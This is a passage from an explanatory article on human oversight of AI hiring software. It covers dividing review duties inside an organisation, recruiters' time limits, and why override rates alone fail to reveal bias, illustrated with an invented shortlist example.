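The experiment was about error rather than bias. Everyone could see that the drone had crashed, whereas a recruiter who approves a biased list may never find out that it was biased. Participants also had no real stake in the result. They rated only their own responsibility, the AI's and the developer's, so the experiment does not show how they would have judged an employer that had restricted their options.

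### Dividing the duties inside an organisation

An employer can make blame fairer in advance by giving each duty to someone with the power and information to perform it. The table shows one way to divide the duties for hiring software, and much the same division would work in a bank or a benefits office.

| Duty | Who should have it | When it would be fair to blame them |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the software and its use | A named senior manager | They approved it without seeing test results by group, or despite bad results |
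| Compare outcomes by group | An analyst with access to all decisions | They did not make the comparison, or kept quiet about a gap |
| Stop the software | A manager who will not suffer for missed hiring targets | They knew about a serious problem and let the software keep running |
| Give reviewers enough time and information | The reviewers' manager | They knew that reviewers could not do the job and changed nothing |
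| Review individual cases | A recruiter | They had the time and evidence to spot an unfair result but approved it anyway |

In a small company, one person may have several of these duties. That is acceptable if she has the time and authority for all of them. But the person who bought the software should not be the only one judging whether it works, because she would have to admit her own mistake to stop its use.

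If a recruiter needs ten minutes to read an application carefully, 200 applications take about 33 hours. An employer that allows one eight-hour day leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. It has decided in advance that nobody will read most of them carefully, and it should not blame the recruiter for the result. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green describing human overseers as "on a tight schedule", with many cases to review.

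Sterz and colleagues suggest several other ways to help. Training can include examples of the system's errors, which can make people better at spotting such errors later. Hiding the scores at first, as a Colorado employer might, could reduce their influence, although people tend to like the system less when they have to think for themselves first. Software could select which outputs a person needs to review, leaving out applicants it had clearly assessed fairly. This would save time, but if the selection is itself biased, the reviewer may never see the people it harms.

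*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, adds that motivating and satisfying work could make supervisors more likely to want to do the job well. This is plausible, but it is a recommendation rather than a tested result. Motivation also helps only if the supervisor can act on it.

Many employers will want a number that shows whether review is working. The easiest to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, but by itself it is almost no help in detecting bias. Suppose three recruiters each replace ten of the 60 names on the invented shortlist (20 women and 40 men). Each has an override rate of about 17 percent.

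| What the recruiter changes | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces ten men with ten women | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Replaces ten men with ten other men | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Replaces ten women with ten men | 10 | 50 | 0.20 |

An employer that looked only at the override rate would think all three recruiters had done equally well. Counting overrides separately for men and women would reveal the difference, but the employer would also need to know how well qualified the applicants were to tell which recruiter was right.

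A very low override rate can show that review is failing if the employer knows how often the software is wrong. If 70 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers change only 10, at least 60 mistakes got through. If they change 70, the rate is less informative, because they could have corrected every mistake or changed 70 good recommendations. If the software is nearly always right, a good reviewer will also have a low override rate.

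To find out which, the employer could have a second person assess a random sample of applications without seeing the software's score or the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include applications that the first reviewer left unchanged, because deference would show up there. The second person may be biased too, so the employer should still compare the final results by group. If that comparison shows a gap that no individual reviewer could have seen, the employer should first question whoever approved the software and whoever was supposed to monitor the totals.
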